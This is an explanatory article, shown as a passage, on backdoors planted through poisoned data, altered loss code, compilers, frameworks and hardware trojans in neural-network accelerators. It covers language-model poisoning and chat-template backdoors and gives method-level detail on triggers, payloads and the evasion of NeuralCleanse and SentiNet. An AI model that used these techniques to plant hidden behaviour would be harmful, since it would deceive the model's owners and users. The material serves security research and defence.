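# Backdoors in the software and hardware that run neural networks

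## How a network runs on a machine, and how poisoned-data backdoors work

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers so that the function does something useful, such as telling a stop sign from a speed-limit sign. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. That condition is called the trigger, and it is usually a pattern in the input. The hidden behaviour itself, such as forcing a wrong label, is called the payload. Without the trigger the system works as its owner expects, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the backdoor.

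Most research on backdoors concerns attackers who tamper with the training data or the weights. But a model needs software and hardware to carry out its arithmetic, and whoever controls them can change the result without touching the data or the weights. The stack is everything that executes a model, from the programming library down to the chip. Concern about such attacks predates modern neural networks. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) cites the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can insert a backdoor into software whose source code is clean.

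### What the file holds and what the machine supplies

Networks compute in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. In the notation of Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, one layer is

H_l = f_l(W_l · H_(l-1))

Here H_(l-1) is the list of numbers that layer l receives. For the first layer, this is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. For later layers, the numbers are activations, the intermediate values that the network computes. W_l is the layer's table of weights, and the dot stands for matrix multiplication. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight and adds up the products. W_l also includes the bias, a constant that each neuron adds to its sum. The activation function f_l then transforms each sum. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest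 unchanged. In a network that classifies inputs, the last layer yields logits, one raw score for each possible class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Suppose a layer receives the numbers 1 and 3 and has two neurons, with weights (2, −1) and (0.5, 1). The weighted sums are 2·1 − 1·3 = −1 and 0.5·1 + 1·3 = 3.5, and ReLU turns them into 0 and 3.5. A model file stores the four weights. It may also list, in order, the operations, which are mathematical steps such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. But the code and circuits that multiply, add and replace negatives with zero belong to the stack. If somebody altered the machine's ReLU so that it returned 50 for one rare input value, the layer would give a wrong result for that value even though the file was unchanged. Clements and Lao (2018) attack a network's operations in this way in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network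 Operations*, and note that nobody can discover the change by analysing the model's architecture or weights.

Model files often hold more than weights. Files in Python's pickle format can run code as they load. The newer safetensors format reduces that risk, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that it does not address malicious behaviour in the model itself. Language models also tend to come with a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's words before the model processes them. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor that sits entirely in the template, with the weights unchanged.

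### One prediction, from framework to chip

Suppose a car's camera photographs a stop sign. The car's software passes the picture to a framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which developers use to build and run models. The framework loads the model's weights, puts its operations in order and feeds in the pixels.

To make the model run fast, a compiler usually translates its description into code for a particular kind of chip. Clifford and colleagues describe the levels of this translation. The top level is a graph of which operation feeds which. Many compilers then produce a more detailed version that specifies memory use and which work can run in parallel. The bottom level is a language tied to the hardware, such as CUDA for Nvidia's chips. Some systems keep the graph and interpret it at run time, calling compiled pieces as they go. Others compile the whole model ahead of time into a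 single binary, which makes the original graph much harder to recover.

The code for the computationally heavy operations comes from libraries. A library routine is ready-made code for one job, here multiplying two matrices, that specialists have tuned for the chip. Its instructions reach the chip through a driver, the program that lets the operating system pass data and work to a device. The device also runs firmware, which is software stored on the device that controls it at a level below the operating system.

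The multiplication happens in an accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. It may be a GPU, an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after manufacture) or an ASIC (a chip with a circuit fixed for one purpose). Many accelerators lack the memory to hold a whole model. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes how software streams the weights and inputs to such a chip in pieces, over a series of computations, while the chip keeps no record of which model or layer a piece belongs to. The weights have often also been quantised, meaning converted from 32-bit floating-point numbers to ones with fewer bits, which take fewer resources to multiply. So even on a machine nobody has tampered with, the circuit may multiply slightly different numbers from the ones training produced. The results pass back up through each layer until the software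 picks the highest logit, which here is the one for "stop sign".

Not every system has all these parts in this order. FINN, an open-source compiler for FPGAs, generates a circuit for one specific network, with a dedicated processing unit for each layer, so compiling the model and designing the chip's circuit are a single process (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026, *FINN-Tro*).

Even machines that nobody has tampered with produce slightly different numerical results when their GPUs differ in design. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can shape a model so that these differences cause it to make different predictions for the same input on different hardware. A prediction therefore depends on both the weights and the stack that runs them.

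### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A conventional backdoor is introduced through training and leaves the software and hardware that run the network unchanged. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019; first circulated in 2017) describes a user who outsources the training of a network. The user fixes the number of layers, their sizes and the activation function, and the trainer returns only the weights. The user then tests the network on examples held back from training and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a certain level. A malicious trainer therefore has to hide the misbehaviour in the weights alone and still pass this test.

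Gu and colleagues did this by data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training data. They copied some of the training images, stamped a small pattern on each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted the pattern to produce, and trained on everything together. Training looks for the weights W that make the total error smallest:

W* = argmin_W Σ_i L(F(x_i, W), z_i)

Here x_i is a training example, z_i its label, F(x_i, W) the network's answer and L the loss, a measure of how far the answer is from the label. The stamped images add more terms to the sum. To keep all the terms small, the network has to react to the stamp when it is present and behave normally when it is absent. Ordinary optimisation finds weights that do both, and the association between stamp and label is spread through W.

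Gu and colleagues first tested handwritten digits, which a network trained without poisoned data labeled correctly 99.5% of the time. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. They tried all 90 ways of making a network mislabel one digit as another. The error on images without the trigger rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the false label to at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

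Traffic signs gave a more realistic test. The data comprised 8,612 images of American signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning), and the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three stickers:

| Trigger in the training data | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean images |
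|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% |

They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The middle column is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload takes effect. The right-hand column is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high attack success rate so that the backdoor is dependable, and high clean accuracy so that nobody becomes suspicious. Comparing figures between papers takes some care. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, for instance, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) count the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. If such a count includes images that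 already belonged to the target class, a network without a backdoor will also score well above zero, at around 10% for ten equally common classes.

Training on poisoned data leaves traces in the weights. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that seemed only to recognise the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer that became active only when the sticker was present. The backdoor persisted in a much weaker form when the researchers kept the image-processing layers, including these neurons, and retrained the rest on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network never trained on poisoned data scored 72.7% on clean images and 70.2% on triggered ones.

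Later work showed that poisoning needs very little data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the training set. With about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 clean ones, their attack on a face-recognition system succeeded more than 90% of the time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

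Generated text has no single correct label, so Souly and colleagues adapted the measures. In one experiment, the trigger was meant to switch the model's output from English to German. They defined the attack success rate as the share of triggered texts that switched to German, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered texts that stayed in English. They also measured "near-trigger accuracy", the share of texts that stayed in English after a phrase resembling the trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor.

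An attacker who already has a network's weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning any data. Hong and colleagues directly changed the weights of trained networks and reached attack success rates of at least 96% while losing less than 3 points of accuracy. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies sparse edits of this kind across 18 language models from 14 architecture families. These edits too can leave traces. In one altered copy of the model Phi-2, a statistical check flagged one of the two blocks of weights that the edit had changed.

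### Poisoning a model and tampering with the stack

Gu and colleagues mention an easier design, in which a second network runs beside the first, detects only the trigger, and overrides the first network's answer when the trigger is present. They ruled this out because the user specifies the architecture, so they had to fit the detector into the same weights that do the network's normal task. An attacker who controls the compiler or the chip doesn't have that restriction and can put the detector and the override in the machine instead. Clifford and colleagues added such a detector during compilation and report an attack success rate of 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. For the attack by Gu and colleagues, they give an average success rate of 92.7% and an average accuracy loss of 2.4%, but they warn that the papers in their comparison used different models, data and triggers.

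A data poisoner needs influence over the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as control over a subset of that data, by inserting or modifying samples. If a model learns from the public web, publishing pages there may be enough. An attacker who targets the software or hardware that runs the model needs a place in its supply chain. For chips, Warnecke and colleagues list the possible attackers as the designer, outside firms that sell ready-made circuit blocks, anyone who can intercept design files in transit, and the factory. They argue that a single rogue party is often enough. For compilers, Clifford and colleagues consider a tampered compiler program, a malicious contribution to an honest compiler, and a model that users download already compiled.

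These positions are hard for an attacker to reach, at least in hardware. Warnecke and colleagues regard their attack as within reach of nation-states and multinational corporations. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, who split a backdoor between a model and a chip in *HAMLOCK* (2025), acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed on deep-learning accelerators. The case for taking hardware backdoors seriously rests on laboratory demonstrations and known backdoors in other kinds of chip.

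Poisoning leaves evidence in the weights and, if someone kept the training set, in the doctored examples. An attack on the software or hardware that runs the network may leave no evidence in either place, so defences that inspect data or weights may find nothing.

The two kinds of backdoor also differ in how many models and machines they affect. A poisoned model has its backdoor in every copy, whatever machine runs it. A tampered stack may affect every model that runs on it, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes attacks on shared machine-learning code as having the widest set of victims. But a stack backdoor no longer affects a model once the owner moves it to a clean machine, and some are designed to affect few models. The chip that Warnecke and colleagues altered runs every model correctly except one target.

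NIST's terminology does not settle whether backdoors in the software and hardware that run neural networks are attacks on machine learning or a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. NIST counts control over a model's source code and third-party libraries among the capabilities of an attacker on machine learning, but leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. A chip that makes a network misread stop signs when triggered fits either description. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) takes the broader view, grouping attacks through libraries and hardware with those through data, models and individual neurons.

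### What "no access to the parameters" can mean

Stack attackers are often described as having no access to the model's parameters. This can mean that they lack read access (they can't see the weights), write access (they can't change them), or both. Published attacks differ in which kind of access the attacker lacks.

Clements and Lao assume an attacker in the supply chain of a chip that has the network's weights wired into it. The attacker can therefore read every weight, but knows none of the training data. The attacker needs the weights to work out which change to a layer's output will produce the wrong answer. This attacker could also alter the weights, but changes the circuit instead.

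Warnecke and colleagues consider a harder case, because manufacturers usually build accelerators before the models that will run on them exist. They designed a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuit, that stays dormant until someone extracts the model from a device in use, calculates a few replacement weights and loads them into the chip. In their traffic-sign example, the chip swaps 30 weights, or 0.069% of the total, as they stream in. The stored file never changes, so it passes any cryptographic check even though the circuit multiplies different numbers. The assumption that this attacker cannot change the parameters therefore holds only for the stored file.

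An attacker who cannot read a model's weights can still get a backdoor into them. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the attacker poisons the training data but never sees the model. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), the attacker tampers with a piece of training code and then does not see the data, the training run or the finished network. In both cases, the victim's own training writes the backdoor into the weights.

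Ahmed and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with the FINN compiler without seeing the user's data or trained model. The compiler adds logic that counts predictions and, at a set number, alters the logits just before the chip picks the highest. The attack requires no knowledge of the weights. Because its trigger is a counter, the attacker can choose when the network fails but not which inputs it fails on. In the harshest version, the payload switched on at the fifth prediction and stayed on, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12%. Anyone who ran a few dozen images would notice that, though Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could pick a larger count or a gentler change. The compiler backdoor of Clifford and colleagues is also independent of the weights but responds to a pattern in the input, so an attacker without access to the data or model is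 not limited to counters.

The attackers with the most access can both read and write. In the attack by Amgain and colleagues on image classifiers, the supplier edits a few neurons so that they react strongly to the trigger, and builds a chip that detects the reaction and forces the label. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models and assumes a supplier who prepares both the model file and the accelerator for a customer. The edited model still behaves normally on a trusted machine, but comparing its weights with the original file the customer handed over would reveal the edits.

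## Changing a single mathematical operation

When Clements and Lao wrote *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* in June 2018, the only earlier kind of hardware attack on a neural network they knew of was fault injection, which corrupts the stored weights of a chip already in use. They proposed changing the circuit that does arithmetic with the weights before the chip ships, and leaving the weights themselves alone. As an example, they imagine someone who profits from sales of a particular drug and tampers with a diagnostic device so that it misdiagnoses selected patients. In November 2018, they presented the method again in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network Operations*, with altered activation functions as the test case.

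In Clements and Lao's attack, the trigger is one particular input, which they call the input key. By contrast, the sticker that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger worked on any stop sign.

### From a chosen input to an altered operation

The attacker starts by choosing the key, x̃, and a layer l to tamper with. This divides the network into the layers before l, layer l itself and the layers after it. Running the key through the network gives H_(l-1), the input to layer l, and H_l, its output. The later layers, written F_(l+1:L) in a network of L layers, turn H_l into a score for each class. The attacker then looks for a list of changes, p, that makes the later layers pick the class the attacker wants, ỹ:

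F_(l+1:L)(H_l + p) = ỹ

Most entries in p should be zero, because every activation that the attacker changes needs extra circuitry.

Finding p resembles the search for an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that an untampered network misclassifies it. Clements and Lao adapted a method for altering images from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) because it is designed to change as few values as possible.

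The method relies on the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that give the rate at which each output changes with each input value. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes logical AND. For the input (1, 0.37) it returns 0.11, and for (1, 0.43) it returns 0.95. The derivative is large in that region, so an attacker who computes it can tell that a small change there will have a large effect.

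A saliency map then condenses the table into one score per input value. The score is high if raising that value would raise the network's output for the wanted class and lower its outputs for the others. The attacker changes the highest-scoring values, recomputes the table and repeats until the network outputs the wanted class. On handwritten digits, this produced the chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

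Clements and Lao take the derivatives with respect to the activations in H_l instead of the pixels:

J[i, c] = ∂F_(l+1:L)(H_l)[c] / ∂H_l[i]

Each row i belongs to one activation and each column c to one class. An attacker who wants a specific wrong class gives activation i the score

S[i] = β_p·|d_p⁻| + β_a·d_t⁺ + β_s·Σ|d_j⁻|

The first term measures how fast the score of the currently predicted class falls as activation i rises, and is zero if it doesn't fall. The second measures how fast the target class's score rises. The third adds up how fast the scores of all the remaining classes fall. The β constants set how much each term counts. In an "untargeted" attack, where any wrong answer will do, the attacker rewards rises in the scores of every class except the predicted one. For targeted attacks, Clements and Lao also compute a second map showing which activations are worth lowering, which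 made the search faster.

The activation function can limit how far an attacker can change a value. Tanh returns only numbers between −1 and 1, so once an activation reaches that limit, the attacker has to change another activation. ReLU has no upper limit in theory, but the chip's number format imposes one.

Finally, the attacker builds the changes into the circuit. A trigger circuit compares the numbers arriving at layer l with the recorded H_(l-1). When they match closely, a switch called a multiplexer passes on the altered values in place of the correct ones. The attacker can instead redesign a multiplier or an activation function so that it returns a wrong result for those numbers. The layer computes correctly for all other inputs.

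### A toy example

Suppose the key reaches a layer as the numbers (1, 2), and the layer turns them into three hidden values, h1 = 2, h2 = 0.5 and h3 = 1. The network then computes two logits:

A = h1 + 0.5·h3 = 2.5

B = 2·h2 + 0.5·h3 = 1.5

The network answers A, and the attacker wants B. The Jacobian and the resulting saliency scores, with every β set to 1, are:

| Hidden value | Effect on A | Effect on B | Score |
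|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| h3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising h1 would only help A. Raising h3 would raise both logits equally and so never change the answer, though h3 still gets a small score because it raises B. The best choice is h2, and B's logit exceeds A's once h2 is above 1. If the tampered operation returns 1.5 for h2 instead of 0.5, B's logit becomes 3.5 and the network answers B.

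The weights in the two formulas are unchanged, so the weight file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, still matches.

To fire only on the key, the trigger circuit needs to check both numbers arriving at the layer, not just h2. Suppose the layer computes h2 as −0.5 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second. The key's (1, 2) gives 0.5, but so does (3, 4), so a circuit that fired whenever h2 was 0.5 would fire on both inputs.

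### Results on digits and small photographs

Clements and Lao tested the method on two image collections with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They trained a seven-layer network for each, with accuracy above 99% on MNIST and above 80% on CIFAR-10. They simulated the tampered networks in TensorFlow rather than building a chip, and ran each experiment at least 1,000 times.

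The table shows targeted attacks on ReLU networks. Each key was an ordinary image from the test set. "Effectiveness" is Clements and Lao's term for the attack success rate. The numbers of altered neurons, in brackets, are approximate and come from multiplying the published shares by the size of each layer.

| Layer | Neurons (MNIST) | Altered | Effectiveness | Neurons (CIFAR-10) | Altered | Effectiveness |
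|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 0.18% (28) | 100% | 28,800 | 0.34% (98) | 97% |
| 2 | 31,360 | 0.06% (19) | 98% | 50,176 | 0.53% (266) | 100% |
| 3 | 11,760 | 0.14% (16) | 98% | 18,432 | 0.53% (98) | 100% |
| 4 | 15,680 | 0.09% (14) | 100% | 2,048 | 0.66% (14) | 100% |
| 5 | 5,880 | 0.39% (23) | 99% | 1,024 | 0.90% (9) | 100% |
| 6 | 150 | 1.83% (3) | 100% | 180 | 2.11% (4) | 97% |
| 7 | 10 | 22.17% (2) | 100% | 10 | 29.30% (3) | 97% |

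Later layers generally need fewer altered neurons because less computation separates them from the answer. The effect of a change in layer 1 passes through six more layers, where ReLU may replace it with zero or a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each patch may discard it. A change in layer 6 feeds directly into the final scores. The trend is uneven, though. In the MNIST network, layer 5 needs more altered neurons than layer 4, and in the CIFAR-10 network, layer 2 needs the most.

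The share of neurons altered still rises towards the output, because the layers shrink faster than the number of altered neurons does. In the MNIST network, 19 neurons are only 0.06% of layer 2, while three are about 2% of layer 6. A single neuron is 10% of the output layer, and altering one there was enough for untargeted attacks.

The number of changes an attacker must make also depends on the activation function and the key. With random images as keys, a targeted attack on layer 5 of the MNIST network altered 0.09% of the neurons under ReLU but 1.51% under tanh, whose narrow range limits the effect of each change. In the CIFAR-10 network, random images required fewer changes than real photographs, about a ninth as many in the second layer.

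Clements and Lao's abstract gives a smaller figure than the table for layer 5 of the MNIST network. According to the abstract, altering 0.03% of the neurons, or about two, was enough to force a specified class. In their detailed results, 0.03% is the figure for untargeted attacks, and forcing a specified class took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons.

### One key and full knowledge of the weights

In every experiment, the tampered network gave the same predictions as the original on all the test data. The trigger's design makes this almost inevitable, because the circuit responds to the activations of a single image, and Clements and Lao removed that image before testing if it came from the test set. The result shows that ordinary accuracy tests would miss the backdoor, but it is little evidence of how well a more flexible trigger would stay hidden.

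Such a specific key also limits the attacker. Unlike an attacker with a sticker, Clements and Lao's attacker has to deliver the key itself, or an input close enough to produce nearly the same activations. Clements and Lao did not measure how close it must be, or whether cropping, compressing or photographing the key stops it from working. The attack therefore looks better suited to systems that accept digital files than to a car's camera, whose pictures of the same object always vary slightly.

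Later attacks use triggers that work on many inputs. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), for example, a modified activation function adds nothing until a detector finds the trigger in the original image. Warnecke and colleagues altered a chip so that it swaps in weights that respond to a small pattern.

*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) describes a simulated backdoor that almost any input can be altered to trigger. Bajcsy and Bros trained tiny networks to sort points on a plane into blue and orange, saved the weights, replaced ReLU with a tampered version and reloaded the same weights. The tampered ReLU adds up codes for the digits of the number it receives and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, such as 256. If this checksum equals a secret value, the ReLU flips the sign of its output. The attacker can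 adjust digits far after the decimal point in an existing point's coordinates until the checksum matches. In one example, changing a coordinate from −0.28759967 to −0.28759969 turned a blue point orange.

The attacker then doesn't need a fixed key, but still needs to know the weights to work backwards from the number inside the network to the coordinate that produces it. Bajcsy and Bros note that chips using fewer digits leave less room for such adjustments. Because there are only 256 possible checksums, some ordinary inputs will match the secret value by chance. In a related simulation that applied the checksum directly to the inputs, 13 test points changed label this way. Bajcsy and Bros also trained a network with the tampered ReLU and then ran its weights with clean code. The backdoor did not carry over, because the network had not learned the checksum pattern.

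Clements and Lao's attacker needs the weights at both stages of the search, using those before layer l to compute the values that the key will produce there and those after it to compute the Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues rank five kinds of attacker by how much they know, and an attacker who has the architecture and weights but not the training data comes second, behind only one who has everything. That level of access is plausible for a chip with the weights wired into it, but much less so for a general-purpose accelerator.

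The amount of extra circuitry the attack requires is also uncertain. Clements and Lao estimate it by counting altered neurons, but this leaves out the trigger circuit. An attack on layer 6 of the MNIST network changes about three outputs, but the layer receives 5,880 numbers. The trigger circuit has to compare all of them with the key, or enough of them to avoid firing on other inputs. Clements and Lao sketch possible circuits without measuring their size. They expect the changes to be too small for existing hardware inspections to detect. They suggest first training the network to resist adversarial examples, so that an attacker would have to alter more neurons and the tampering might become large enough to notice, but they had not yet tested this.

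### An attacker who sees only the middle layers

A company that hires an outside firm to put a network on an FPGA can build the first and last layers itself and give the firm only those in between. The firm then can't work out which numbers a chosen image will produce at its layers, or how a change there will affect the final answer. Clements and Lao's method needs both, so it fails here. In *SoWaF*, Odetola and Hasan (2021) designed an attack for a dishonest firm that has only the middle layers.

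The firm still has the weights of its own layers. It also receives validation data, which are sample numbers for checking that the circuit works. Odetola and Hasan's attacker picks one position in a layer's output, records the values that appear there across the validation data, and chooses a range they seldom fall in. The trigger circuit fires whenever the value at that position is in this range.

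The payload then shuffles the order in which the circuit uses the layer's weights, without changing their values. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, groups its weights into channels that it applies to particular parts of the data. After the shuffle, the circuit multiplies the weights by the wrong data. In a small trial calculation, this changed 72% of the output values by more than 95%. Pooling layers have no weights, so the payload shuffles their output channels instead.

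Odetola and Hasan added the attack to FPGA designs for two small networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and tampered with a different layer in each of five scenarios. In three of these, the attack needed no extra on-chip memory, increased the use of other circuit elements by at most 3.2%, and slowed the network by at most 0.61%. Shuffling the weights of the later convolutional layers was more noticeable because it raised memory use by 26% to 285%.

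In the first scenario, the trigger fired on five to nine images in each batch of 200. Odetola and Hasan do not report how many of those images the network misclassified, so the attack success rate is unknown. The attacker in this scenario also tampers with the network's first convolutional layer, although Odetola and Hasan assume that the attacker has no access to the initial layers. They say the other scenarios behaved similarly.

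The follow-up study *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) assumes the same restricted attacker but uses a payload that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Without knowing the last layers, the attacker can't tell which activations matter and has to disable a great many. In the first convolutional layer of an MNIST network, the attacker had to zero 29% of the activations to reduce accuracy by 10%, 67% to reduce it by 50%, and 92% to reduce it by 90%. Clements and Lao altered only 0.18% of the first layer in their MNIST network, less than a hundredth as much. The comparison is rough, since the networks differ and Clements and Lao calculated their changes for one image at a time.

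The restricted attacker also has less control over the trigger. In *FeSHI*, the payload switches on when an activation falls more than three standard deviations from the average. It switched on for 10 to 20 of 200 images when the circuit monitored every activation in the first convolutional layer, and for zero to five when the circuit monitored only one. The attacker can make the backdoor fire less often by narrowing the condition, but still doesn't know which images will trigger it and can't force a particular wrong answer.

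Odetola and Hasan present the irregular firing as an advantage because it makes the fault hard to reproduce. But their trigger fires on 2.5% to 4.5% of ordinary images in the first scenario, while Clements and Lao's changed no predictions on the test data. An owner who compared the chip's outputs with those of a trusted software copy on a few hundred images would probably see discrepancies. The attacker could avoid this by recording one complete list of activations from the validation data and firing the trigger only when exactly that list recurs. Without the first layers, though, the attacker would not know which image produces it.

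## Tampered frameworks, libraries and training code

An attacker who controls the software that runs a network has access to far more than a firm that builds only the middle layers. The framework receives the original input, holds every weight in memory and returns the final output. It also runs every model its users build with it, so one change to the framework can affect models they train later.

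Few organisations write all of this code themselves. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub at the time: fairseq, transformers and fast.ai. Developers had made thousands of forks (copies they could modify), and it was often unclear who reviewed the changes. The repositories' tests checked the shape of the loss (how its numbers are arranged) but not whether its value was correct. Exact tests are hard to write because GPU results vary with the hardware and with chance.

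What the attacker gains depends on when the tampered code runs. Training code can write a backdoor into the weights, where it remains after the code is gone. Code that runs at inference, when people use the finished model, doesn't have to change the stored weights, but it must be present whenever the attacker wants to use the backdoor.

### Training code that plants a backdoor

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker changes only the function that computes the loss. In ordinary training, the software uses the loss on each batch of examples to compute the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. A separate piece of code, the optimiser, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

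The tampered function computes the normal loss and then does some extra work. It takes examples from the batch, adds the trigger and replaces their labels with the ones the attacker wants. It runs the network on these altered examples, computes a second loss, and returns a weighted sum of the two:

ℓ = α_0·ℓ_main + α_1·ℓ_backdoor

The optimiser minimises ℓ like any other loss, which trains the backdoor into the weights, as poisoned data would. The altered examples exist only in memory, so the training set on disk stays clean.

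Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker sees neither the data nor the model. The attacker still needs to know the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data. For example, white pixels make a poor trigger if the data are photographs of the Arctic.

Blindness makes it hard to choose the α values. If α_1 is too small, the network never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network gets worse at its main task. The right balance depends on the data and the model, and the attacker can't run trials to find it. The tampered code therefore calculates the balance during training with a method from multi-objective optimisation, the study of how to pursue several conflicting goals at once. The method, called the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), computes a separate gradient g for each loss and chooses the α values that make the combined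 gradient as short as possible:

minimise ‖α_0·g_main + α_1·g_backdoor‖², where α_0 + α_1 = 1 and neither is negative

Suppose a network had only two weights, and the gradients were (2, 0) for the main loss and (0, 1) for the backdoor loss. With equal shares, the combined gradient would be (1, 0.5), and a small step against it would reduce the main loss four times as fast as the backdoor loss. MGDA sets α_0 = 0.2 and α_1 = 0.8, which gives a combined gradient of (0.4, 0.8). A small step against this gradient reduces both losses at the same rate.

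Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on four tasks. In the table, "backdoor accuracy" is the attack success rate. Each pair of figures compares a network without the backdoor to one with it.

| Main task | Trigger | Payload | Main accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | 9-pixel pattern | Label "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (pre-trained network) | 9-pixel pattern | Label "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
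| Recognise objects (pre-trained network) | Single pixel | Label "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (pre-trained network) | Toy in the scene | Label "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Multiply or add the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% (multiply) |
| Count faces | Single pixel | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Label "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

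The object-recognition task used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. The number-reading network contained two backdoors. Given a picture of 73, it output 10 with one pattern present and 21 with the other. The film-review backdoor needs no action from the attacker after training, because any reviewer who mentions the name triggers it. Its starting figure of 53% is high because a review can only be positive or negative.

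The face-counting attack is less blind than the others. To teach the network to recognise four chosen people, the code has to identify who appears in each training photograph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could do this by reading the image's metadata or running its own classifier.

MGDA also mattered less than the theory suggests. On the number-reading task, it gave 96.04% main accuracy and backdoor accuracies of 95.47% and 95.17%. Fixed, equal weights on the three losses gave 94.48%, 94.03% and 93.13% respectively. Like MGDA, equal weights require no knowledge of the data, so an attacker using this simpler method would have done nearly as well on this task.

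### Catching the altered loss

The training data are clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested their object-recognition backdoor against three defences that examine the model or restrain its training. NeuralCleanse searches for a small patch that pushes every image into one class, and SentiNet looks for the part of a picture that drives the network's answer. The attack evaded both after they added a third term to the loss, designed for each defence. Gradient shaping limits the influence of unusual training examples. It failed because the tampered code adds the backdoor loss to every batch, so the backdoor is no longer unusual. In all three tests, backdoor accuracy stayed above 99%, and main accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points.

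The proposed defence examines the calculation of the loss instead of the model. PyTorch records the operations that led to the loss in a computational graph, which it uses to work out the gradients. Running the network a second time on triggered examples adds operations to this graph. An expert could check the graph of an honest training run, sign it and publish it with the code. The user's software would then compare its own graph with the signed one at every training step, since tampering with only some of the steps can be enough to plant a backdoor.

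This comparison works only if the attacker controls the loss function and nothing else, because someone who had tampered with the framework could falsify the graph beforehand. The attack's extra calculations also take time and memory, but an owner would notice only if they knew how long training should take on that hardware with those settings.

### A framework that waits for a sequence of pictures

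A company that hosts someone else's model hardly needs a backdoor to give wrong answers at inference. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes ways to audit such companies, notes that they could run a cheaper model than the customer paid for or alter the responses. A backdoor that gives wrong answers only when a trigger appears would help a dishonest host pass the customer's tests.

In *SIN2*, Liu, Wen and Jin (2018) described an early backdoor attack that combined a static model file with the software that runs it, and they tested several versions in an isolated Linux environment. *Stealthy and Flexible Trojan in Deep Learning Framework* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts the whole backdoor in the framework. The attacker runs a hosting platform and hijacks the framework's built-in functions, the ready-made routines that models call. The attack works with any model and doesn't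 require retraining it or changing its weights.

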